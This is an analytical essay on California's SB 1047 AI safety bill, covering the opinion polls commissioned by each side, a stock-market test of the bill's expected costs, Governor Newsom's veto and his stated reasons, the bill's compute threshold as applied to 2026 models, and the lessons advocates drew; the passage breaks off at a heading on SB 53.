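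Calvin agreed that a federal law would have advantages. But Congress could override California at any time, even without passing safety rules, and the final text stated that the law did not apply where federal law pre-empted it. He also doubted that federal agencies could make up for the lack of a federal law. The Supreme Court had just ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and another court had struck down a federal ban on noncompete agreements.

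Lessig saw the bill as a backstop in case Biden's executive order was repealed. He warned in August 2024 that Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order if elected, and Trump later repealed it.

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not state which out-of-state developers it covered. Wiener replied that it applied to companies doing business in California, but he was relying on general legal principles, not a clause in the bill. A court might have had to decide which developers were covered. However, no provision in the final text was meant to take power away from Congress.

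The text cannot settle whether California should have waited, because that is a political judgement. Ball was confident that Congress would act once a model did something truly frightening, but Calvin expected legislators to write bad laws at that point.

### The stock-market test

Scott Alexander reported a test of the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the AI industry. If investors had believed this, AI stocks should have jumped after Newsom vetoed the bill. The day before the veto, a prediction market put the chance that he would sign it at about 33 per cent. After the veto, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index.

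That probability matters because investors would already have expected a veto to be more likely than not. Share prices should have reflected only a third of the damage they expected from the law, and the veto should have restored that third:

expected rise after the veto = chance of signature × damage if signed

| Loss in the companies' value if Newsom signed | Expected rise after the veto |
|---|---|
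| 1% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1% |
| 6% | 2% |
| 12% | 4% |
| 35% | 12% |

Large technology stocks often move by a percentage point or more relative to the index for no obvious reason. Suppose that the average of these four typically differs from the Nasdaq by one point a day. Only a gap of about two points would then be statistically significant by the usual convention, and that corresponds to a 6 per cent loss in the companies' value. The four companies were together worth roughly $9 trillion, so investors could have expected the bill to cost them $500 billion without the test clearly detecting it. Compliance costs as low as Calvin estimated would have been far too small to detect.

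The test does count against the most extreme predictions. Alexander compared SB 1047 with California's rules on gig workers. When voters exempted companies such as Uber from those rules, Uber's shares rose 35 per cent. If investors had expected SB 1047 to damage the four companies that much, the companies' shares should have risen by about 12 per cent after the veto, an obvious jump.

For smaller effects, the test has weaknesses besides noise. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are among the largest companies in the Nasdaq, so Alexander was partly comparing them with themselves. He left out Meta, which had the most to lose. Investors may also have disagreed with the prediction market. If they had put the chance of the bill being signed at only 10 per cent, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect would rise from 6 to 20 per cent.

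Share prices are even weaker evidence of the bill's effect on startups, which are not publicly traded. Alexander argued that harm to startups would have lowered the share price of Nvidia, which sells them chips. But Nvidia earned much of its revenue from the largest technology companies, and a startup that adapts an open-weight model needs far less computing power than one that trains its own. Many such startups could have failed without measurably affecting Nvidia's share price.

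## The competing opinion polls

The polls that each side commissioned on SB 1047 seem to conflict. In May 2024, 77 per cent of likely California voters supported the idea behind the bill in a poll for one of its sponsors. In August, only 28 per cent supported the bill in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported on the day of the Assembly vote, in an edition of Politico's California newsletter titled *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role*, that both sides were using such figures to sway members.

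The polls differed because the pollsters had described the bill very differently, not because public support had collapsed over the summer. Most respondents probably knew too little about the bill to notice what a description left out.

### Questions that listed disasters

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the May poll, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters for the poll, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), by telephone and online, in English and Spanish. The question described a proposal that would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. If a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. The examples of harm were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological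 weapons.

This was a fair summary of the bill's purpose, but it omitted everything opponents disliked, including compliance costs, the new regulator and the bill's effect on open-weight models. Few people would object to reasonable safeguards against a biological weapon. Support was 73 per cent even among Republicans. Overall support rose from 77 to 82 per cent after interviewers gave more information about the main provisions, but the pollster's memo mentions no opposing arguments.

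In September, Economic Security Project Action, the national group linked to another of the sponsors, paid YouGov to poll 1,136 registered voters nationwide, using almost the same description of the bill. About 78 per cent supported the bill, and 80 per cent wanted Newsom to sign it. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gave 80 per cent for both, and Economic Security California Action repeated that figure on the day of the veto. The two-point difference matters much less than the fact that the respondents had approved of a short description and that most of them lived outside California.

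### The Chamber's question

The polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters online for the Chamber between 9 and 12 August. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Just before the question about SB 1047, they rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80 per cent called it very or somewhat important.

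Respondents read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. The pollster did not mention safety tests, cyberattacks or weapons, and gave no argument for the bill. Of the respondents, 28 per cent supported the bill, 46 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent were neutral.

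The Chamber gave Politico the poll result before publishing the question's wording, which it added to its website later on the day of the Assembly vote. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. Her claim was partly true. The bill proposed a new regulator at the time of the survey, and its fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars, though not for small startups. Wiener dropped the regulator three days after the survey ended, so the Chamber was circulating opinions about a version of the bill that the Assembly was no longer considering.

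Wiener called the survey a "push poll". Strictly, that term means campaigning disguised as a survey. Bold Decision did measure opinion, though with a badly loaded question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that the question had produced only 46 per cent opposition.

Rosenblatt also reported that likely voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation, jobs and the economy. He published no question about these concerns. His respondents read the warning about jobs in the question and then said whether they supported the bill.

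### Three polls by a pro-regulation think tank

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which Daniel Colson founded to press for action on catastrophic risks from AI, ran three polls during the summer. Respondents to the July poll, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), read arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents called this fearmongering and predicted that the bill would create needless red tape, drive companies away and particularly harm small and open-source developers. Of the respondents, 59 per cent supported the bill, 18 points below the Binder result, and 20 per cent opposed it.

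This question was much fairer than Binder's or the Chamber's, though it still slightly favoured the bill. Respondents read that developers would be liable for a catastrophe if they "did not take appropriate precautions", and hardly anyone would excuse that failure.

Support then rose to 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent in late August. The first increase is within the polls' margins of error. According to AIPI's *Poll*, opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 per cent, because far fewer respondents were undecided. Among those who gave an opinion, support fell from about 75 to 72 per cent.

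The full 11-point rise is too large to be sampling error alone, but Wiener's amendments are unlikely to explain it. The late-August question, as The American Prospect quoted it, opened with the same sentence as the July one, so respondents learned nothing from it about the changes. Respondents in early August had also opposed several of the concessions that Anthropic wanted. By 69 to 17 per cent, they preferred to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred rather than hold companies liable only afterwards, and by 56 to 16 per cent they wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division. Wiener largely made both concessions about ten days later, yet support was higher in the next poll, so most respondents were evidently judging the general idea of the bill.

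Wiener's office wrote in a press release that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. In the July poll, 64 per cent of them did, compared with 58 per cent of other respondents. But the published percentages imply that only about one respondent in eight worked in tech, which would give that group a margin of error of around 15 points, so the six-point gap is little evidence of a real difference.

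The press release about that poll, AIPI's *New Poll*, also misstated support among tech workers for compulsory testing as 70 per cent. In AIPI's (2024) detailed tables, the figure is 60 per cent, compared with 68 per cent among everyone else. The 70 per cent figure comes from a question about emergency shutdowns.

### The wording a critic helped write

After complaints about the earlier polls, Colson wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. Astral Codex Ten called this an adversarial collaboration, meaning research designed jointly by people who disagree. But Ball represented only himself, and neither the Chamber nor any AI company took part.

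AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the first question in full. The question named the bill and listed its main requirements for developers of large models as "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance". It added that the bill would create a state board to regulate the models and let the attorney general bring civil lawsuits. Respondents then read the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Next came the supporters' argument that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that California had to make sure developers took precautions. The question ended with "Do you support or oppose this bill?"

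Among 1,018 likely voters, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 68 per cent among Democrats, 58 per cent among independents and 53 per cent among Republicans. This poll is the best of those that either side was involved in, because respondents learned about the audits, the board and the lawsuits as well as the dangers. But it left out compliance costs and possible job losses, which the Chamber's question had focused on.

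Support was lower in the follow-up questions. After reading a fuller set of arguments, including the view that Washington should handle long-term risks, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. When respondents also read who was on each side, the split narrowed to 48 and 33 per cent. Nearly all of this second change came from Democrats, whose agreement with the supporters fell from 61 to 50 per cent, while the Republican figure barely moved. This is probably because the named supporters included Elon Musk and the named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, and many voters' views of the bill were weak enough for a familiar name to change them.

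Wording also explains why the polls seem to disagree about who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal government was the best level for AI safety policy and 25 per cent chose the state. In the poll that Ball helped write, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 per cent wanted only federal rules. A voter could consistently prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did nothing.

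### A poll that neither side commissioned

Researchers at the University of Southern California, California State University, Long Beach, and Cal Poly Pomona asked about SB 1047 in a general election survey of 1,685 likely voters. Hetrick (2024), in *Poll*, reported that 56.9 per cent supported the bill and 14.7 per cent opposed it. The result came out on 30 September, the day after Newsom's veto.

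This is the most trustworthy estimate of support, because the researchers had no stake in the bill and interviewed the most people. It is close to the results of AIPI's July poll and the poll conducted with Ball, but far from the Chamber's. More than a quarter of voters neither supported nor opposed the bill.

The table covers California voters except where it states otherwise. A dash means that the published summary gives no figure for opposition.

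| Interviews in 2024 | Commissioned or run by | Pollster | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
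| Published 28 August | AIPI | AIPI | Voters | 70% | – |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | – |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |
| 12–25 September | Three universities | University researchers | 1,685 likely voters | 57% | 15% |

### How much voters knew and cared

Most Californians liked the idea of SB 1047 when a pollster described it without obvious hostility, but it is much less clear that they knew anything about the bill beforehand. The Chamber found that 87 per cent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that question was about AI in general. AIPI did not ask in its July poll whether respondents had heard of SB 1047.

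Other answers in that July poll suggest opinions were shallow. Although 59 per cent supported the bill, only 47 per cent thought their own legislators should vote for it, and 38 per cent were unsure. Yet when the pollster asked how strict the bill was and offered no "not sure" option, 60 per cent called it "just right". Many of these people can't have had an opinion about the strictness of a bill they had first heard of a few minutes earlier, and they chose the middle answer.

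AI was not a priority for voters either. AIPI itself acknowledged that the subject was "less salient" than other political issues. Economic Security Project Action cited a poll by the Latino Community Foundation, which had endorsed SB 1047, showing 75 per cent support among Latino voters in California. But the foundation's *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024) listed the same voters' top concerns as the cost of living, housing, jobs and the economy.

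### Would a veto have cost Newsom votes?

Forty per cent of surveyed voters also reportedly said they would be less likely to support Newsom for president if he vetoed the bill, but the source of this figure is unclear. It does not appear in AIPI's full July results or in its announcements of the early August and September polls. It may come from the late-August poll, which asked about the political consequences of a veto. According to Gardiner and Korte, voters in that poll would blame Newsom if he vetoed the bill and an AI catastrophe then happened. Without the question's wording and details of the sample, the figure deserves little weight.

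Even a well-documented figure of this kind would be a poor predictor of how people vote. People who like a bill tend to use such a question to repeat their approval, and some who say they would abandon a politician would never have voted for him. The question also covers only one decision, while voters in an election compare candidates on many issues and mostly follow their party.

AIPI asked a similar question about state legislators in July. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for their representative if that person supported SB 1047, 16 per cent said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. Thirty per cent of Republicans chose "more likely", but the question did not mention the legislator's party, and very few of them would have voted for a Democrat because of an AI bill.

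Newsom's later polling also shows no sign that the veto hurt him. In Emerson College Polling's 2025 *Voters split on President Trump deploying National Guard to US cities*, he led the field for the 2028 Democratic presidential primary with 25 per cent, up 13 points since June. He might have done slightly better had he signed the bill, but in September 2024 he had good reason to doubt that voters would punish him for a veto.

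## The governor's decision and his reasons

SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024. He could have let it become law without his signature, but he vetoed it, and his written reasons differed from the concerns he had voiced in public.

### What Newsom said in September

On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He warned that signing the "wrong bills" over a few years could have a profound impact, and said he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. The law firm Covington & Burling quoted his concern about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

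Opponents had used the same language. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, still collecting signatures the day before he spoke, warned that the bill would stifle open-source development and have a "chilling effect" on investment. Newsom's use of the phrase suggests that he had absorbed their arguments, though it is too common to show that he took it from them.

Newsom was not against regulation in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quotes him as wanting rules that support "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He also told the conference that he felt a deep responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he thought even its biggest promoters shared. Backstage, he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against the bill.

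Traders on the prediction market Polymarket responded to his remarks by cutting the implied chance that he would sign from 46 to 20 per cent that day, according to Mowshowitz, who replied to the veto line by line on his blog. Dean Ball thought that after those remarks a veto was obvious to anyone paying attention.

### The bills he signed and the advisers he named

Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, some on stage at Dreamforce. Most dealt with a particular use of AI. One required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, another extended child pornography laws to AI-generated images, and a third made health care providers tell patients when AI had written a message about their care.

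AB 2013, the law on training data, was broader. From January 2026 it required anyone offering a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of the data used to train it. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had no exemption for open models and would also apply to people who modified them. Someone who published a cheap fine-tune would therefore have had duties under AB 2013 but not under SB 1047. Newsom's concern for open-source developers was evidently selective, although publishing a summary is a much lighter burden than liability for a catastrophe.

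He vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday. Ball suspected that he had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice. The same day Newsom named three experts to help lead the state's work on "responsible guardrails" for generative AI:

- Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued against the bill in Fortune;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research;
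- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society.

He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophes. The experts' working group issued its final report in June 2025, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in her startup, "did get to Newsom in the end". One appointment is weak evidence for that, since Li was among the best-known AI scientists in the state and Newsom had an obvious reason to consult someone who shared his doubts. But he appointed none of the bill's leading academic supporters, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

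### The argument of the veto message

Newsom (2024) opened his message to the Senate by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made four main points:

1. Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.
2. A law that covered only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", and might hold back useful innovation as well.
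3. The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
4. Rules have to keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence, including what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom also accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in matters of national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act.

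With these concessions, Newsom rejected some of the opponents' favourite arguments. OpenAI had wanted to leave the national security risks to the federal government, and Lofgren had thought the science too immature to justify such a law. Newsom did not mention the business groups' complaints, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), about "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability" and "industry-killing" checks on cloud customers. He also did not mention open-source software, his main worry at Dreamforce.

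### Is size a poor measure of danger?

Newsom was right that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Assembly privacy committee's staff had acknowledged this in June, while recommending the bill. But that is a reason to regulate small models as well as large ones. His warning about a false sense of security was weaker still, because it would apply equally to each of the narrow laws he had signed that month.

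Few people on either side believed that Newsom wanted a broader bill. Mowshowitz thought a lower threshold, or none, would only have made a veto more likely. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether a single person in California believed the bill's narrow scope was the real reason for the veto. Piper saw good arguments for and against the bill but did not count this among them, because treating the most expensive models differently kept the field open to small companies.

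Newsom's allies praised the veto for other reasons. Pelosi thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just complained that the bill left small models out. Andrew Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, wrote "We won!" and thanked those who had fought to protect open models.

### Would rules on uses have worked?

The point about deployment is convincing for some risks. In a news report that Mowshowitz quoted, Ben Fritz and a colleague explained that smaller models sometimes handle medical records or help run electrical grids, while larger ones may only answer customers' questions. Errors matter more in a hospital than in a shop, so rules against them should take account of where the system is used.

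SB 1047 was mainly about deliberate misuse and loss of control. A criminal planning a cyberattack can use the same general model that a shop uses to answer customers. The bill would have put no duties on the shop, but the model's developer would have had to test and protect the model as a whole, however customers used it. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer would be "in the clear" once it had released a safe model. That overstates the point, because the yearly reviews and audits would have continued.

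His larger argument was that rules on uses cannot stop a dangerous general model, because people can quickly adapt it to almost any purpose. A developer has little control over what the public does with its model, and none once the weights are published. Terrorists and hostile states will ignore a list of forbidden uses, and a future model that acted on its own might do harm that no user intended. By then nobody could recall the model or undo the damage, so the developer has to take precautions before release.

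This argument is very strong for open-weight models and weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, where staff can watch for misuse and ban users. But the company has to do that monitoring, so the state would again need to put duties on developers. Mowshowitz went too far in writing that use-based rules would do "essentially nothing" about existential risk. Controls on the materials for biological weapons, which Lofgren and Eshoo had proposed, would make an attack harder even for someone with a very capable model.

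Ball opposed SB 1047 but was alarmed by the alternative of regulating uses of AI. He pointed to rules under one of Newsom's own executive orders that made would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI, and called this "no way to run a civilized economy". A small business that used AI would usually have had no duties under a law based on model size, but might have had many under a law on uses. Samuel Hammond, another commentator, predicted that opponents would regret rejecting the narrower approach.

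### Did the bill lack evidence?

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" in a statement issued with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He pointed out that leading AI experts had helped craft it, but their involvement shows that the bill drew on expertise more than that it rested on evidence. The safety tests he had cited to the Senate Judiciary Committee were some evidence, but they could not show that a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would be dangerous.

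Newsom never explained what an "empirical trajectory analysis" would involve. Requiring proof that a model had enabled a disaster would contradict his statement that California could not wait for one. If he meant tests showing that models were getting closer to dangerous abilities, SB 1047 would have required developers to run those tests and keep the results. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance as a better approach, but it was unfinished and no company had to follow it.

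Newsom's argument that the bill could not adapt to new technology was stronger, but only partly right. The state could have updated the computing threshold, but not the $100 million training-cost threshold.

### Why had nobody told Wiener?

Wiener wrote that he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He had good reason to complain, since the size threshold had been in the bill from the start and he had rewritten much of the rest to satisfy critics. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, similarly argued that Newsom could have told Wiener at any stage that the bill did not go far enough, or signed it and asked the legislature to extend it later.

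The governor's office did negotiate over other bills. The day before, Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and according to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he had offered several amendments, which the other side did not accept. Wiener has a stake in how his dealings with the governor are seen, but if his account is right, Newsom's office chose not to negotiate over SB 1047 as it had over the truck bill. That choice is hard to explain if a better threshold would have won Newsom's signature.

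### The best case for the message

On a generous reading, Newsom's complaints that the bill did too much and too little are compatible, because a badly targeted rule can burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. If he thought the bill had this flaw and expected other states to copy it, he could reasonably prefer to spend a year working out a better rule.

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) noted that the veto message did not deny that SB 1047 was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful models. They also noted that ordinary negligence law still applied to developers. But the veto left each company to decide for itself what care meant until somebody sued, and the state would have no power to act against a company that refused to test its model.

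Ball defended only one part of the message, believing that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI in future. Mowshowitz at first thought Ball accepted Newsom's whole explanation, but Ball corrected him. Ball has turned out to be right about Newsom's intentions, since Newsom convened the working group and signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

SB 53 also counts against the first point of the veto message. According to the National Law Review, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and keeps its strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. By signing it, Newsom accepted the same computing threshold, along with a second test of size. He could reply that a crude threshold matters less in a law that requires less of companies, or that the working group had by then supplied the evidence he wanted.

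### What the models of 2026 say about the threshold

Later evidence supports Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size better than his own arguments did. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the count included the later stages of training as well as the first.

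Most of the year's Claude models would therefore have fallen outside SB 1047. Lowering the operation count would not have brought them in, because the $100 million condition would still have applied. The real threshold was whichever condition was harder to meet:

effective threshold = the larger of (the state's operation count) and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

| Market price of 10^26 operations | Operations that cost $100 million |
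|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| $80 million | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |

In 2025 experts estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If that cost were $80 million, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have cost $72 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. The law would therefore not have covered that model even if the state had cut the operations threshold to a tenth of its original level. Only the legislature could have changed that, by lowering the cost threshold.

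The bill would probably still have covered the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan had written "most", so Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10^26 operations. Nesov supposed that one version of Fable took 3 × 10^26. At $80 million per 10^26 operations, it would have cost $240 million and remained a covered model until that price fell to about $33 million. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic would have had to write and publish a safety protocol for its best model but not for most of the others.

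That is roughly what the drafters intended, since they wanted the bill to cover the next step in capability. But the gap would have grown over time. Once better methods let another developer match the previous year's best model for $50 million, that developer could have published the weights without taking on any of the bill's duties for developers.

Newsom had predicted danger from "smaller, specialized models", but these are general models that developers have learned to train more cheaply. The spring version of SB 1047 covered them through its test of similar performance, which the Claude models at the frontier in 2026 would almost certainly have met. Wiener removed that test in June 2024. SB 53 now has the same weakness. According to the State of California's list of official reports, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January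 2027 and every year after that.

### Which explanation of the veto fits best?

Mowshowitz offered three possible explanations for the veto: Newsom feared for the industry, the industry had lobbied him successfully, or he was thinking of the presidency. Another possible explanation is opposition from Democrats in Congress. These explanations overlap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

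Sincere worry about the industry is the best-supported explanation. Newsom voiced this worry publicly before the veto, and it fits his career. The Los Angeles Times traced his interest in politics partly to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In his 2013 book, *Citizenville*, he complained that governments were slow to adopt technology. He had also vetoed an earlier version of the driverless truck bill in 2023. Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation, which backed SB 1047, said that "his favorite word is 'innovation'". This explanation also accounts for the odd choice of arguments in the veto message, since calling the bill too narrow sounds better to voters than saying it might annoy the state's largest industry.

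There is plenty of evidence that technology companies had access to Newsom, but little that they bought the veto. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign. Ron Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings were among the donors who each gave more than $100,000 to fight the 2021 recall. Google's founders attended Newsom's 2008 wedding, and Marc Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child.

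But Newsom was willing to oppose the industry. That same year he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and in 2022 he had signed a children's privacy law that NetChoice then sued to block. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said there were plenty of issues on which the industry wished Newsom had decided differently. The industry was also divided over SB 1047, although its most famous supporter of the bill, Elon Musk, was a poor advocate because Newsom had recently promised to outlaw the kind of doctored political video that Musk had shared. The most likely influence on Newsom was that he spent much of his time among people who thought the bill would do harm, and he was already inclined to agree with them.

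Presidential ambition is the weakest explanation for the veto. Newsom had an interest in keeping wealthy donors friendly, but so does any ambitious governor when donors dislike a bill. Polls showed public support for SB 1047, and its sponsors had appealed to the same ambition when they asked him to sign. If Ball was right that Newsom timed the announcement so that a football game would draw attention away from it, Newsom did not expect the veto to make him popular.

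Federal Democrats probably made Newsom's decision easier. With Pelosi and eight House members on record against the bill, he could veto a measure passed by his own party without looking like a lone defender of the technology companies. The members of Congress who wrote to him stressed the likely harm to open-source software, according to Roll Call, and he raised the same worry at Dreamforce, but he rejected their case for leaving the subject to Washington. Mowshowitz also mentioned speculation that powerful people did not want to give Wiener a victory, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

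Newsom most likely vetoed SB 1047 because he feared it would hurt an industry he admired and the state depended on. Lobbyists and donors reinforced that fear, and Pelosi and her colleagues made a veto politically easier. The size threshold did have weaknesses, but he probably cited them because they were the most presentable objection to a bill he had already decided against.

### Why the legislature did not override the veto

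An override might have been possible, since only the Assembly had fallen short of two thirds, and some of its members had not voted. But members who avoid voting on a bill have even less reason to vote to override a governor of their own party, who will decide on their other bills the following year.

The timing was also bad, because legislators had finished their regular work for the year at the end of August and leaders would have had to call them back around the November election. Wiener did not publicly ask for this on the day of the veto. He said he looked forward to working with the governor's new advisers in the next session, and a new bill with Newsom's support had much better prospects than a fight with him over the vetoed one.

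## What advocates concluded from the veto, and how those conclusions have fared

After the veto, a popular AI "hacker house", where programmers live and work together, threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

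In the weeks after the veto, the bill's supporters argued about why they had lost and what to try next. Most of their conclusions have since been tested, because Newsom signed a narrower bill a year later and in 2026 asked for much of what he had rejected.

### The lessons supporters drew in 2024

Scott Alexander gave the fullest account on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the public and the legislature had been on the advocates' side, calling the average Californian the bill's most important supporter and noting that it had passed both houses relatively smoothly. On his account, the governor was the only person the campaign had failed to persuade.

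Mowshowitz also concluded that concessions had not won over any opponents. They had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to large companies, and supporters "offered those guarantees gladly". Newsom then vetoed the bill for covering only large models. Mowshowitz thought that, in general, powerful people who don't want to give their real reason make up another, often by reversing a complaint they made earlier.

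Alexander attributed the defeat to the other side's better connections. He argued that the investors who opposed the bill had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", while the AI safety movement was young and cared about too many other things to get involved in a governor's recall election.

Supporters disagreed more about what to do next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that would combine SB 1047 with rules on jobs, actors' rights, disinformation and other present-day harms.

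Alexander was open to working with the left, partly because some of its writers had moved towards his position. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, wrote that he had once thought most claims about AI were hype but changed his mind after using the technology. Alexander thought his own side had moved too, because in 2010 it had worried only about runaway superintelligence and now it also worried about bioterrorism, great-power conflict and inequality.

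Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, advised against such an alliance, though he admitted it "could even work". He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits of frontier models, protection for whistleblowers, and transparency requirements for AI labs. He bet that serious work on any one of these would produce something sensible.

Another option was a ballot measure, which lets Californians pass a law by popular vote that the governor cannot veto. But a measure needs hundreds of thousands of signatures and an expensive campaign. Support for SB 1047 had also fallen in the 2024 polling when respondents heard more of the arguments and learned who was on each side, and a well-funded opposition would have made sure voters learned the same things. Wiener went back to the legislature instead, so nobody knows whether a measure modelled on SB 1047 would have passed.

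Several supporters predicted that the industry would regret the veto. Alexander wrote that a frequent theme was that SB 1047 was the best deal large technology companies would ever get, and that anti-technology socialists would write the next one. Mowshowitz expected Newsom to regulate the uses of AI instead, with an ever-growing list of things businesses must prevent their systems from doing. He called this potentially "one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history".

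### The advisers' report

Alexander had no faith in the experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto. He compared their appointment to O.J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer, and wrote that Newsom obviously had no plan for a stricter bill.

The group published its draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), it asked legislators to consider four steps:

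- making AI companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities;
- having an independent third party evaluate models;
- protecting whistleblowers;
- assessing the need for a system to inform the government of harmful models.

SB 1047 had contained a version of each of the four steps. Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's most influential critics, helped lead the group, so her appointment did not have the result Mowshowitz feared. But the group only asked legislators to consider these steps, which do not include liability or a shutdown requirement.

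Newsom released the final report on 17 June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). It drew on "empirical research, historical analysis, and modeling and simulations", the kind of evidence he had found lacking in SB 1047. Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI rules. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued that California could instead "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders" (quoted in GovTech).

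### SB 53

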